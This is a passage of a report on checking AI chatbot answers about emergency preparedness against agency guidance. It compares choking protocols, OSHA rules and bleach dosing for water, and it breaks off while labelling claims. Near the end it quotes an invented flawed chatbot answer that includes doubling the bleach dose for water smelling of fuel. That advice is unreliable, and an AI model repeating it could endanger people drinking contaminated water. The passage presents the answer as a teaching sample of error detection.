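# Checking AI answers about emergency preparedness against agency guidance

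## The tools, the agencies and the questions people ask

In the United States, advice on emergencies comes mostly from public bodies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) covers disasters, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers health, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces, and the National Weather Service covers dangerous weather. Many people now get this advice second-hand from AI systems. An AI system's answer may match what the agency published, omit much of it or contradict it, and it tends to read equally well in each case. Checking the answer means comparing it with agency guidance (the published advice or rules of a public body responsible for the hazard), finding where the two differ and judging whether the differences could hurt anyone.

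### Three kinds of question

Someone who asks what belongs in an emergency kit wants standing advice. FEMA (2026), in a bulletin for National Preparedness Month, points readers to the kit list on Ready.gov, its preparedness website, and suggests gathering supplies over time, starting with canned food and first aid supplies already in the house. The list changes slowly and varies little between states. A reader has weeks to act on it, and an answer that omits an item such as a can opener does little harm.

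"Is my street under an evacuation order?" is a question about a current event, so general knowledge can't answer it. The answer has to come from a live alert, meaning an official warning or order in force at a given place and time. It can change within an hour and may be different two streets away.

Someone whose dinner guest is choking needs to know what to do immediately. As with the question about the kit, the guidance changes slowly, since first-aid bodies publish the steps and revise them only every few years. But the person asking has minutes at most and can't compare sources. The right instruction is close to useless if it comes in the fourth paragraph, so order and brevity are part of what makes an answer correct.

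Real questions do not always fit one category. "There's smoke on the ridge behind us, what should I pack?" is worded like a question about emergency kits, but a packing list would be a bad answer if the sheriff had ordered everyone to evacuate ten minutes earlier.

### How the tools produce an answer

Nearly all of these tools contain a language model. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of answers so that it responds to questions. When someone asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

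The model doesn't look anything up during that cycle. It will usually get advice right if that advice appeared thousands of times in the training text, such as storing a gallon of water per person per day. It may get a rule that changed last spring wrong, and readers can't tell the difference from the prose. State of the Planet, the news site of Columbia's climate school, describes a review of disaster chatbots that found their training data was often outdated, incomplete or not locally relevant. The review also found that most of the chatbots depended on users knowing what to ask. Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, two people who type the same question can get different answers, which makes the tool harder to test.

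Whoever runs the tool can steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt might restrict answers to one agency's documents, or require any answer about a life-threatening injury to start with advice to call 911. The same model can behave quite differently under two system prompts, so a test of one product is weak evidence about another built on the same model.

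Retrieval means fetching documents or data at the time of the question and giving them to the model to answer from. Jiao, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMate*, describe an emergency assistant that works this way with documents from FEMA and the CDC. Their software cuts each document into chunks of about 100 tokens and converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same manner and looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The measure is cosine similarity:

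cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A is the vector for the question and B is the vector for a chunk. The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which the system treats as unrelated. The system gives the model the best-matching chunks along with the question. SafeMate also groups chunks and summarizes the groups, so that it can search a long manual at several levels of detail. It checks each draft answer against the retrieved text a second time and flags or rejects answers with too little support. It can also call outside services for live information, such as weather data.

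Retrieval gives the model a passage to work from, which is better than relying on memory, and a human checker can compare the answer with that passage. But cosine similarity measures how close texts are in subject, so a superseded page on flood cleanup, or a page for another state, can score as high as the right one. Summaries are also risky because a word like "unless" is easily lost when a paragraph is shortened to a line.

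The kinds of tool differ mainly in what surrounds the model.

| Tool | What the answer rests on | Can it reflect an order issued an hour ago? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Training text, plus web search where the product has it | Only if it searches and finds the official page |
| AI summary in search results | Web pages that the search engine ranks highly | Sometimes, perhaps mixed with older pages |
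| An agency's own chatbot | That agency's documents | Only if the agency connects it to incident data |
| Assistant connected to an alert feed | Live official data, which the model puts into words | Yes, if the feed is working and the location is right |
| Small model on a phone | Training text, perhaps a few stored documents | No, when there is no network |

A California state agency runs a chatbot for wildfire questions, and researchers have studied an assistant for severe weather and a first-aid model that runs on a phone. Models small enough for a phone are generally less capable than those in data centers, but they still work when cell service is down.

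### Who publishes what, and for whom

Federal law makes FEMA the lead agency for disaster preparedness, response and recovery, according to a note in *FEMA Assistance for Disaster Survivors* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Ready.gov is FEMA's site for households. FEMA also offers officials and community groups a toolkit of preparedness messages whose wording they can adapt, so slightly different versions of the same advice circulate under different local names.

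The CDC publishes health advice for the public, such as how to make water safe after a flood or keep a generator's exhaust out of the house. It also publishes more technical guidance for clinicians and health departments. A passage written for a nurse can be accurate but unsuitable for a frightened parent.

The National Weather Service issues forecasts, watches and warnings to the public and to the broadcasters, app makers and emergency managers who pass them on. A watch means that conditions favor a hazard, and a warning means that the hazard is happening or about to happen. Evacuation orders generally come from state or local officials. Mercado (2026), in *How to fact-check during and after a disaster*, lists the local emergency agency as a reliable source because cities, counties and states each have an emergency management department that handles the response and communicates with the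 public in its area.

Information on local pages also goes out of date fastest. In the summer of 2026, Marathon County, Wisconsin, told residents they had until August 31 to apply for FEMA aid. A chatbot that repeated this in September would have given useless advice, even though it was quoting a real government page. The local role may also be growing. Foxhall (2026), in *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods*, reports that the agency is telling states to lead disaster response.

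An official source can contain AI output. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that the manager had made the graphic with a chatbot and that it was meteorologically wrong. Bittle also writes that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think the practice is already pervasive in state and local departments.

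OSHA differs from the others in that much of what it publishes is law. Employers must follow its standards and also, as OSHA's *Laws and Regulations* explains, a General Duty Clause that obliges them to keep workplaces free of serious recognized hazards. Its rule on emergency action plans shows how exact an answer sometimes has to be. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency action plans* (2002), still in force in July 2026, an employer needs such a plan whenever another OSHA standard in the same part of the code requires one. The plan must contain at least:

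- procedures for reporting a fire or other emergency
- evacuation procedures, including the type of evacuation and exit routes
- procedures for employees who stay behind to run critical operations before they leave
- a way to account for everyone afterwards
- procedures for employees with rescue or medical duties
- the name or job title of each person whom employees can ask about the plan

The employer must put the plan in writing and keep it at the workplace, but a firm with 10 or fewer employees may explain it orally instead. The rule also requires an alarm system with a distinctive signal for each purpose, and trained employees to help others evacuate. The employer must go over the plan with each employee when the plan is first drawn up, when the employee is first assigned to a job, when the employee's duties under the plan change, and when the plan itself changes.

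The plausible sentence "every employer must have a written emergency action plan" wrongly turns a conditional duty into a universal one and omits the exception for small firms. OSHA's *Evacuation Plans and Procedures eTool*, a plain-language version of the same material, lists the required elements of a plan, followed by others that are merely helpful. An answer that presented all of them as required would misstate the law, though it would still be good safety advice.

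### How many people ask

The firmest figures concern chatbots and health in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter use chatbots daily. About four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% to get news. Good Morning America's *Americans increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 20% use them for medical advice, but mistakenly presents Pew's percentages as shares of chatbot users rather than of all adults. The same article cites a June 2026 study by the health research group KFF, in which 29% of Americans said they use AI at least monthly for health information and advice.

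OpenAI reports larger numbers than Pew and KFF. According to its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, and in the company's own survey three in five US adults had used AI for health or healthcare in the previous three months. That includes insurance and billing as well as illness, which probably explains part of the difference. Dodds, in *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*, notes that 55% of those users had checked or explored symptoms. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes patients using the answers to decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care.

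OpenAI also reports that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours. This is weaker evidence of urgency than it may seem, because the company defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, and questions spread evenly around the clock would fall outside those nine hours more than 60% of the time. A more informative figure is the roughly 580,000 health messages a week from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, where the quality of an answer matters more.

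None of these numbers covers emergencies alone. If a hypothetical 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT a health question each day had an urgent one, that would be 400,000 people a day. Questions about disasters are even harder to count. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026) found that a disaster or extreme weather had affected the households of 22% of registered voters in the past year, so the potential demand is large. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), people mostly named weather apps (65%) and television (47%) as their sources of local forecasts, but the pollster did not offer AI as an answer.

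Individual cases show both help and harm. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT's answer warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and chose this example itself. Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, describes chatbots as the latest technology to lead to wilderness rescues.

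### What federal agencies run

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), but many are not in service. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside group's rebuild of the list, counts 1,040 entries as deployed and 1,479 as not yet deployed, and most of the rest are in pilots or retired. Rea (2026), on an events company's blog, puts the number of chatbots in use across government at 180 or more, but that figure doesn't show how many the public can use.

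FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had just over 200 active uses of AI in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Law enforcement is the largest category, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department's general chatbot, DHSChat, is for staff only, as Boyce (2024) wrote at its launch in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. A generative AI pilot that FEMA described in 2024 helped communities write plans for reducing hazards, so its users were local planners, not residents with questions.

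FEMA offers the public a phone app with real-time weather alerts and safety tips. Survivors can apply for aid online or call a helpline, which FEMA (2025) advertises as available in multiple languages. GAO's *Improving FEMA's Assistance for Disaster Survivors* reports that callers have faced long waits, and some people on hold may ask a chatbot instead.

Federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The policy presumes that certain uses, such as law enforcement and biometrics, are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition. FedScoop counted 51 high-impact systems at DHS and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that the department decided were not, mostly on the ground that they only support a decision.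 A public chatbot for emergency advice could arguably be classified either way, because it only informs a resident's decision, but someone alone with a choking guest may act entirely on its answer.

### Validation and assurance

Validation is checking that a tool does its job in its intended use. Assurance is justified confidence that it will. Suppose a county asks a chatbot 200 questions about emergency kits, compares the answers with Ready.gov and finds them sound. The county has validated the chatbot for questions about kits but not about evacuation orders, and the result may no longer hold if the supplier changes the model. Assurance requires both the test results and reasons to think they will hold, such as someone who watches for changes, a plan for when the alert feed fails, and a person with the authority to switch the tool off.

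RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) finds that emergency managers are choosing AI products in a crowded market with limited time, technical capacity and standardized information about how the tools perform in their work. Federal disclosures are also limited. Of the 445 high-impact systems in the AI Analytics register, agencies report completed pre-deployment testing for 45 and independent review for 37. For 318, they provide no information on either, though those systems may still have been tested.

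## When agency guidance can serve as the standard of correctness

Anyone who validates a tool needs something to compare its answers with, and published guidance is the obvious choice. It is public and usually free, so two checkers who disagree about an answer can open the same page. Its authors have normally looked at more evidence than a checker has time for. In workplace safety, an inspector will hold an employer to the official text whatever a chatbot told the employer. So testers often count an answer as correct if it agrees with the agency. That inference needs five things to be true:

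1. Guidance exists for the question.
2. The version in use is current.
3. It applies to the person asking, in the place where they are.
4. The responsible authorities agree with one another.
5. The guidance is right.

All five sometimes fail. Testers compare a tool's answer with a reference answer, which is written from guidance and checked by experts. When one of the five fails, the tester can usually fix the problem by changing the reference answer, but the last is harder to fix.

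### Gaps and old pages

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to use a suction device on a person who is choking. Couper, Abu Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Removal of foreign body airway obstruction (BLS 368)*, reviewed the evidence on choking for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, a consortium of national and regional councils. They found one series of ten patients for these devices and thought this was too little evidence to support any recommendation. The Australian Resuscitation Council's *FAQ*, in a copy dated August 2026, does not recommend or endorse the devices either. An answer of "never use one" would go further than the reviewers or the council did, because declining to recommend a device is weaker than warning against it.

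Someone who wants guidance as the standard can reply that it covers choking, though not the device. The reference answer can require the usual steps first, and an expert can decide what a good answer may add about the device.

The council's position on nasal adrenaline is harder to use as a test standard. Australia's medicines regulator has approved a nasal spray, and the Australasian allergy specialists' society publishes instructions for using it. The council discussed changing its first-aid advice for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and decided to wait for better direct evidence, but a parent who has the spray and no injector can't wait for that evidence. Someone with clinical training has to decide the right answer for that parent, and the test should record it as that person's decision.

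A review date is a rough guide to whether a page is current. elearnhere's *Choking*, a British training page updated in June 2026, lists the National Health Service's first-aid page as last reviewed in March 2022 and due for review in March 2025. The NHS page was more than a year overdue, yet its steps for a choking adult still matched the flow chart in Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult choking* (2025). Advice can also change when no review is overdue. For years the American Heart Association taught abdominal thrusts alone for choking adults, but in October 2025 it added back blows as the first step. An answer that matched its advice in September was missing that step by November.

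The practical solution is to store the date with each reference answer and recheck the source on a schedule. An overdue review date is a reason to check a page, but the page may still be correct.

### Rules, advice and orders

Whether a text applies to someone depends partly on what kind of text it is. An OSHA standard is binding, and an inspector can cite and fine an employer who breaks it. Advice on Ready.gov or a CDC page is not legally binding. An evacuation order comes from an official with legal power over a particular place, and it stays in effect until an official lifts it. Penalties for ignoring an evacuation order vary by state.

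Rules, advice and orders mostly address different people, which limits how often they conflict. When they do conflict, an order in force comes before standing advice. A household checklist might include gathering documents, packing pet food and filling the car, but most of those steps no longer matter if a deputy at the door tells the family to leave now. An order also comes before an employer's plan. The federal rule on emergency action plans allows for employees who stay behind to run critical operations, but having such a plan doesn't by itself exempt those employees from a sheriff's order.

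When a rule and a piece of advice differ, the rule determines what the law requires. If the advice is stricter, an employer can normally satisfy both by following it. A 911 dispatcher's instructions should take precedence over a general first-aid page, even though they are not law, because the dispatcher is responding to the actual patient.

An order can also become outdated. If fire has closed the road that officials named an hour ago, an answer that repeats the route is dangerous, even if its source is official.

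Even binding rules vary by state. Federal law lets a state run its own workplace safety program, known as a State Plan, if its standards are at least as effective as the federal ones. About twenty states do this for private employers, who then answer mainly to the state. Federal OSHA has no standard specifically for wildfire smoke, so it relies on the catch-all General Duty Clause and its general rules about respirators. California and Oregon do have smoke standards, which apply when the Air Quality Index for fine particles reaches 151 in California (section 5141.1 of its Title 8 regulations) and 101 in Oregon.

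When the air quality index is 120, a roofing company in Portland, Oregon, must offer its crew respirators if it can't reduce their smoke exposure in some other way. In Sacramento, California's smoke rule doesn't apply until the index is higher. In Houston, which is under federal OSHA, no smoke rule sets a threshold. The correct answer to "Does my boss have to give me a mask today?" therefore depends on the city, and a reference answer based only on federal pages would be wrong in Portland.

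Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), slides for a safety discussion at the university, warns of this mistake. According to the slides, general AI tools apply federal OSHA rules where a state plan such as California's sets a higher standard, and they mix American standards with Canadian ones. The slides include no worked example or test, so they are better evidence of what safety staff worry about than of how often the mistake happens. It is still plausible, because general writing about American workplace safety tends to describe the federal rules.

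A tester can account for differences between state and federal rules by naming the state in the question. If the question names no state, the reference answer should require the tool either to ask which state applies or to give the federal position and mention that state rules may be stricter.

### A choking adult

First aid for choking is a good test of whether authorities agree, because the instructions are short and several organizations have published them. In the United States, the usual authorities are two charities, the American Heart Association and the American Red Cross, so a tester who accepted only government sources would miss the main ones.

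*Part 7* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on basic life support for adults, recommends letting someone with a mild airway obstruction cough while a rescuer watches for signs of worsening. The signs of a severe obstruction are a weak or absent cough, an inability to speak or a change in color. The rescuer should then give five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts, and repeat the cycle until the object comes out or the person becomes unresponsive. An abdominal thrust (the Heimlich maneuver) is a hard inward and upward pull just above the navel, usually from behind. The association gives this sequence of back blows and thrusts its strongest class of recommendation.

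The Australian and New Zealand Committee on Resuscitation (ANZCOR) approved its current Guideline 4 in April 2021. For a blocked airway, the guideline calls for rescuers to start with up to five back blows, checking after each one whether the airway has cleared. If the airway is still blocked, they give up to five chest thrusts at the same point as CPR compressions, but sharper and slower. ANZCOR does not recommend abdominal thrusts because of reports of life-threatening complications.

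The Australian Resuscitation Council's FAQ still referred readers to this guideline in August 2026. The Better Health Channel, the Victorian government's health site, gives the public the same sequence and adds that the person should be bent well forward for the back blows. The position predates the current text. The Queensland Ambulance Service's *Foreign body airway obstruction* (2020) already reported that the Australian council did not recommend abdominal thrusts, and it described the area as controversial for lack of evidence.

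The American bodies differ as well. The American Red Cross' *Management of Foreign Body Airway Obstruction*, last updated in 2023, allows "abdominal and/or chest thrusts" after the back blows. A tester comparing two possible answers for a conscious adult would get these results:

| Authority | Back blows, then abdominal thrusts | Back blows, then chest thrusts |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association | Correct | Wrong for most adults |
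| American Red Cross | Correct | Correct |
| Resuscitation Council UK | Correct | Not on its chart |
| ANZCOR | Wrong, on grounds of safety | Correct |

An answer that is right in Chicago can contain a critical error in Sydney, meaning a single wrong or missing instruction serious enough to fail the whole answer. For example, *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) graded a first-aid model against ANZCOR's guidelines and capped any answer that included abdominal thrusts at 1 out of 5.

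Neither side has better evidence, since both draw on much the same studies. ANZCOR cites the review by Couper and colleagues, and Julie Considine, a principal reviewer of the ANZCOR guideline, co-wrote it. The review rated all its evidence on back blows and thrusts as very low certainty, but still made a weak recommendation for abdominal thrusts when back blows fail.

| Technique | Patients whose airway cleared | Reported cases of injury |
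|---|---|---|
| Back blows | 75 | 4 |
| Abdominal thrusts | 417 | 52 |
| Chest thrusts or compressions | 28 | 5 |

ANZCOR bases its case largely on the last column, where abdominal thrusts look by far the worst. (Its guideline refers to 52 observational studies, but the review found 52 cases in 49 studies.) The column doesn't show how often people used each technique, and abdominal thrusts may have more reported injuries partly because rescuers have used them far more. Dividing injuries by successes doesn't help, because the two mostly come from different studies. The resulting ratios, about 0.12 for abdominal thrusts and 0.18 for chest thrusts, would reverse the ranking.

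The American Heart Association acknowledges in its guideline that abdominal thrusts have caused deaths from a torn aorta and a ruptured stomach. It also cites a study of 709 people in which back blows cleared more airways and caused fewer injuries than thrusts. It still recommends thrusts, and says it alternates them with back blows to be consistent with its guidelines for infants and children. ANZCOR gives more weight to avoiding a known injury. Better evidence might resolve the disagreement, but Couper and colleagues thought a randomized trial was unlikely to be possible, so a tester can't count on the agencies agreeing.

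Even within one country, the right instruction depends on the person. The flow chart in the American Heart Association's *Adult Foreign-Body Airway Obstruction* (2025) replaces abdominal thrusts with chest thrusts in late pregnancy or when the rescuer can't reach around the patient's abdomen. An answer that omits chest thrusts is fine for most choking adults, but it's a serious mistake if the question mentions that the person is eight months pregnant.

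Someone who wants to keep guidance as the standard can choose the authority by location, which settles most cases. When the location is unknown, the reference answer can require the steps all of these bodies share (get help, start with back blows, begin CPR if the person becomes unresponsive) and accept either kind of thrust. An Australian reviewer could fairly object that this compromise accepts an instruction ANZCOR considers dangerous. The reference answer should not reward a tool for setting out both methods and their histories, because the rescuer would have to choose between them while someone can't breathe.

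### Guidance that changes, disappears or is disputed

An answer can agree with agency guidance and still be wrong. The case for using guidance as the standard is that the realistic alternative in an emergency is the model's own judgment, and a mistake there could reach thousands of people at once. A mistake in guidance is at least public, and a body is responsible for correcting it. This argument depends on the agency having followed a sound process. It is a good argument for choking advice, because the American Heart Association grades its evidence, discloses conflicts of interest and sends its drafts to outside reviewers.

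Using agency guidance as the standard also depends on the page still being online. At the end of January 2025, the CDC took down many pages and datasets to comply with an executive order on gender. They included the Social Vulnerability Index, which emergency planners use to find neighborhoods likely to need the most help in a disaster, though the index later came back. On February 11, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that the group Doctors for America had named in a lawsuit, and some returned with a notice that the administration rejected their content. That month, FEMA removed its Future Risk Index, an online map of projected losses from climate hazards, and outside engineers rebuilt it from saved data.

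The index and the map were planning tools. Losing them would make it harder to answer "which parts of my county are most at risk?" but would not change what to do in a flood. The restored pages with notices are a more unusual problem for a tester, because the agency was publishing a text and disowning it at the same time. A reference set that stores only web addresses doesn't record these changes. Dated copies show what the agency advised on a given day, though someone still has to decide whether the advice stands.

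On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote its page on autism and vaccines and reversed its message. The page had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim" because, it said, studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It cited a federal law on the quality of information that agencies publish, and it accused health authorities of having ignored studies that supported a link. The CDC left up the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, and said in a note that it did so because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

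The American Academy of Pediatrics objected that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. The American Medical Association warned that the new text would spread confusion and distrust. In December the World Health Organization announced that its vaccine safety committee had re-examined the evidence and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism.

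The CDC's argument is right on one narrow point. Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine much more than some others given in infancy, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine found the evidence on one of those others, the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, inadequate to decide either way. But no safety claim can meet a standard that requires ruling out any possible effect. A study can show that any effect must be smaller than some amount, and larger studies can lower that amount, but never to zero. The CDC could not say that bottled water is safe to drink after a flood if it applied the same standard.

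A reference set built in October 2025 would have marked "vaccines do not cause autism" as correct. If it had been refreshed automatically from the CDC's site in December, it would have marked the same sentence wrong because the CDC had changed its page, though no new study had overturned the old ones. A chatbot that retrieved the new page and quoted it faithfully would have scored full marks for telling parents something the main medical bodies reject. This matters for emergency preparedness because, in a measles outbreak, a parent may well ask about autism and about getting a child vaccinated that week in the same message.

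Using the consensus of several authorities as the standard works for vaccines, where the CDC stood nearly alone against the professional bodies, but not for choking, where a majority vote would mark the Australian answer wrong in Australia. The two cases differ in how the dissenting body reached its position. ANZCOR published its reasons and the review behind them, and it disagrees with the Americans about how to act on weak evidence. The CDC dropped a well-supported conclusion on the instructions of a political appointee. A tester who isn't a vaccine expert can still notice this, and it is reason enough to refer the question to experts.

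### Building a reference set

A usable rule is to record five things with every reference answer: the named authority and the exact document, the jurisdiction, the date of the version with a saved copy, the order of precedence among sources, and any expert decision. For the choking question, an American entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority and document | American Heart Association, adult basic life support guideline, section on choking |
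| Jurisdiction | United States |
| Version | October 2025, copy saved on the day of writing |
| Precedence | A 911 dispatcher's instructions come first |
| Expert decision | Accept chest thrusts as an alternative, because the American Red Cross does; name of the clinician, date and reason |

The precedence field needs a general order behind it, or different people will fill it in differently. A reasonable one runs as follows:

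1. An order in force at the place, or instructions from responders dealing with the incident.
2. A binding rule, with the state's version ahead of the federal one where a State Plan covers the employer.
3. Current advice from the public body responsible for the hazard.
4. A guideline from a recognized professional body or charity, where no public body has published detailed advice.
5. A recorded expert decision, where all of these are silent.

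This standard needs one exception. If an agency reverses its advice without new evidence, or the main professional bodies formally object, the tester should suspend the question until experts have reviewed it. The experts may then put a professional body's guideline ahead of the agency's page. Because this lets the experts decide what counts as correct, the entry should include their names and reasons so that others can challenge them. The exception should not apply to live orders. A resident who thinks an evacuation order is mistaken can raise it with the county afterwards, and a chatbot shouldn't encourage anyone to stay behind to dispute it.

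The choice of document matters as much as the choice of authority. *HandsOnAid* would fail an answer on drowning that followed the Australian Resuscitation Council's FAQ. Its answer key follows ANZCOR and requires rescue breaths before chest compressions, but the council recommends in the FAQ that members of the public start with compressions and then give breaths, as in any other resuscitation, because there is no evidence for or against either order and one sequence is easier to remember.

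## How to check an answer against guidance, claim by claim

Once a checker has a reference answer with its source, date and jurisdiction, they need to check each statement in the AI answer against the guidance to see whether it is right, and then go through the guidance to see whether the answer leaves anything out. Someone who just reads the answer and looks up whatever seems doubtful will miss most omissions, because they are checking only what the answer includes.

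The full procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Find the passage of guidance that governs each claim.
3. Label each claim.
4. List the keypoints the guidance requires (the minimal facts or instructions that a correct answer must contain) and mark which are missing.
5. Compute the scores, and check separately for critical errors.

### Splitting, searching and labeling

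A single claim is a statement that a checker can mark right or wrong as a whole. Sentences usually contain too many facts to be marked this way. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

Conditions have to stay attached to the claims they limit. "Add 8 drops" and "add 8 drops if the bleach is between 5% and 9%" are different claims, and the first could be wrong for someone whose bleach is a different strength. Language models can do most of the splitting. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Those answers were biographies and encyclopedia-style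 entries, which probably contain fewer conditions than safety advice, so a person should still review the claims.

Searching for a governing passage for each claim works better than searching once for the whole question. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built an automatic checker for answers about cancer treatment. It performed better when it fetched new guideline passages for each fact than when it reused the passages it had found for the question.

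Each claim then gets one of five labels:

- **Supported:** the current guidance for this user's location gives the same instruction under the same conditions.
- **Contradicted:** the guidance gives an incompatible instruction.
- **Not addressed:** the chosen sources don't cover the point.
- **Out of date:** an earlier version supports the claim, but the current one doesn't.
- **Wrong jurisdiction:** another authority's guidance supports the claim, but not the guidance that applies to this user.

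Only claims with the first label count as correct. It is useful to keep the other four labels separate because they call for different fixes. For example, an outdated claim suggests that the tool needs newer documents, and a claim from the wrong jurisdiction suggests that it should ask where the user is.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-written research reports, uses similar labels and has two rules worth borrowing. Failing to open a page does not count as a contradiction, and neither does a passage about different conditions. The benchmark also has a "partial" label, which a checker of short safety answers can mostly do without, because splitting a half-right claim further usually produces one right claim and one wrong one.

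### What the agencies advise about bleach

Suppose someone in Houston asks, after a summer flood, how much household bleach makes a gallon of water safe to drink. Three federal sources cover the question: the CDC's *How to Make Water Safe in an Emergency*, in a copy from August 2026; the EPA's *Emergency Disinfection of Drinking Water*, updated in February 2026; and Ready.gov's *Water*, last updated in February 2021.

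| | CDC | EPA | Ready.gov (*Water*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using bleach | Use bottled water, or boil | Use bottled water, or boil | Boiling is the safest treatment |
| Product | Unscented household bleach | Regular unscented bleach, not color-safe or with added cleaners | Regular bleach, not scented, color-safe or with added cleaners |
| Strength | 5% to 9% (separate dose for 1%) | 6% or 8.25% | 5.25% to 6% only |
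| Dose per gallon | 8 drops | 8 drops of 6%, or 6 drops of 8.25% | ⅛ teaspoon |
| Cloudy water | Filter or settle; double the dose | Filter or settle; double the dose | Strain or settle; no mention of doubling |
| Waiting time | At least 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The EPA and Ready.gov add that the water should smell slightly of chlorine at the end. If it doesn't, the user should repeat the dose and wait another 15 minutes.

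The doses differ less than they appear to. Multiplying the number of drops by the bleach's percentage strength gives a rough measure of the chlorine. The EPA's two doses, 8 drops of 6% bleach and 6 drops of 8.25% bleach, come to 48 and 49.5. The CDC gives one dose of 8 drops for everything from 5% to 9%, so its figure ranges from 40 to 72. For 1% bleach it raises the dose to 40 drops, which comes to 40. Teaspoons are less exact. The EPA's table equates 16 drops with ¼ teaspoon in one column and 12 drops with ⅛ teaspoon in the next, so a checker should accept Ready.gov's ⅛ teaspoon as equivalent to 8 drops.

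Some differences are real. Ready.gov rules out 8.25% bleach, for which the EPA gives a dose. The two agencies that double the dose for cloudy water don't make clear whether water that has run clear through a filter still needs it. And boiling times depend on altitude. The EPA advises three minutes above 5,000 feet, while the CDC sets the line at 6,500 feet, so Denver, at about 5,280 feet, gets three minutes from one agency and one minute from the other. (The EPA's page also converts 5,000 feet to 1,000 meters, which is really about 3,300 feet.)

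All three are current federal advice, so a general order of precedence doesn't determine which to follow, and the tester has to record a decision. A reasonable choice for Houston is to follow the CDC, and to accept the EPA's 6 drops if the answer specifies 8.25% bleach for that dose. The CDC's first instruction is to follow the label, which can change the dose. Clorox's *How to Disinfect and Purify Drinking Water with Bleach* gives 4 drops a quart, twice the figure in the CDC's table. Someone who uses the manufacturer's higher dose because it is on the bottle is still following the CDC's advice.

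The reference answer then needs eight keypoints:

1. Boil the water if you can, and use bleach only if you can't.
2. Use plain, unscented household bleach.
3. Follow the label's directions for drinking water if it has any.
4. Otherwise, add 8 drops per gallon for bleach between 5% and 9%.
5. Filter cloudy water or let it settle first.
6. Double the dose for cloudy water.
7. Wait at least 30 minutes before drinking.
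8. Don't drink water that may contain fuel or toxic chemicals, because bleach can't make it safe.

The list leaves out altitude and the double dose for very cold water because neither matters in Houston in summer, though a list for Denver in January would need both. The Houston list also leaves out bottled water, on the assumption that anyone asking has none. It's best to write the list before reading the tool's answer, because a fluent answer can seem complete even when it omits points.

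### A flawed answer, labeled

Here is an invented answer of the kind a chatbot might give:

> Boil the water for one minute if you can, because boiling works better than bleach against some germs. If you can't boil it, add 6 drops of plain, unscented household bleach per gallon, or ¼ teaspoon if you have no dropper. Filter cloudy water through a clean cloth first. Double the dose if the water is cloudy or smells of fuel. Stir, wait 30 minutes, and add a little vitamin C powder to improve the taste.

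It contains twelve claims.

| | Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boil the water if you can | Supported | All three sources |
| 2 | Boil it for one minute | Supported | All three, at Houston's altitude |
| 3 | Boiling works better than bleach against some germs | Supported | CDC |
| 4 | Use plain, unscented household bleach | Supported | All three |
| 5 | Add 6 drops per gallon | Out of date | An older EPA sheet |
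| 6 | Or add ¼ teaspoon per gallon | Wrong jurisdiction | Washington State's dose |
| 7 | Filter cloudy water through a clean cloth | Supported | All three |
| 8 | Double the dose if the water is cloudy | Supported | CDC and EPA |
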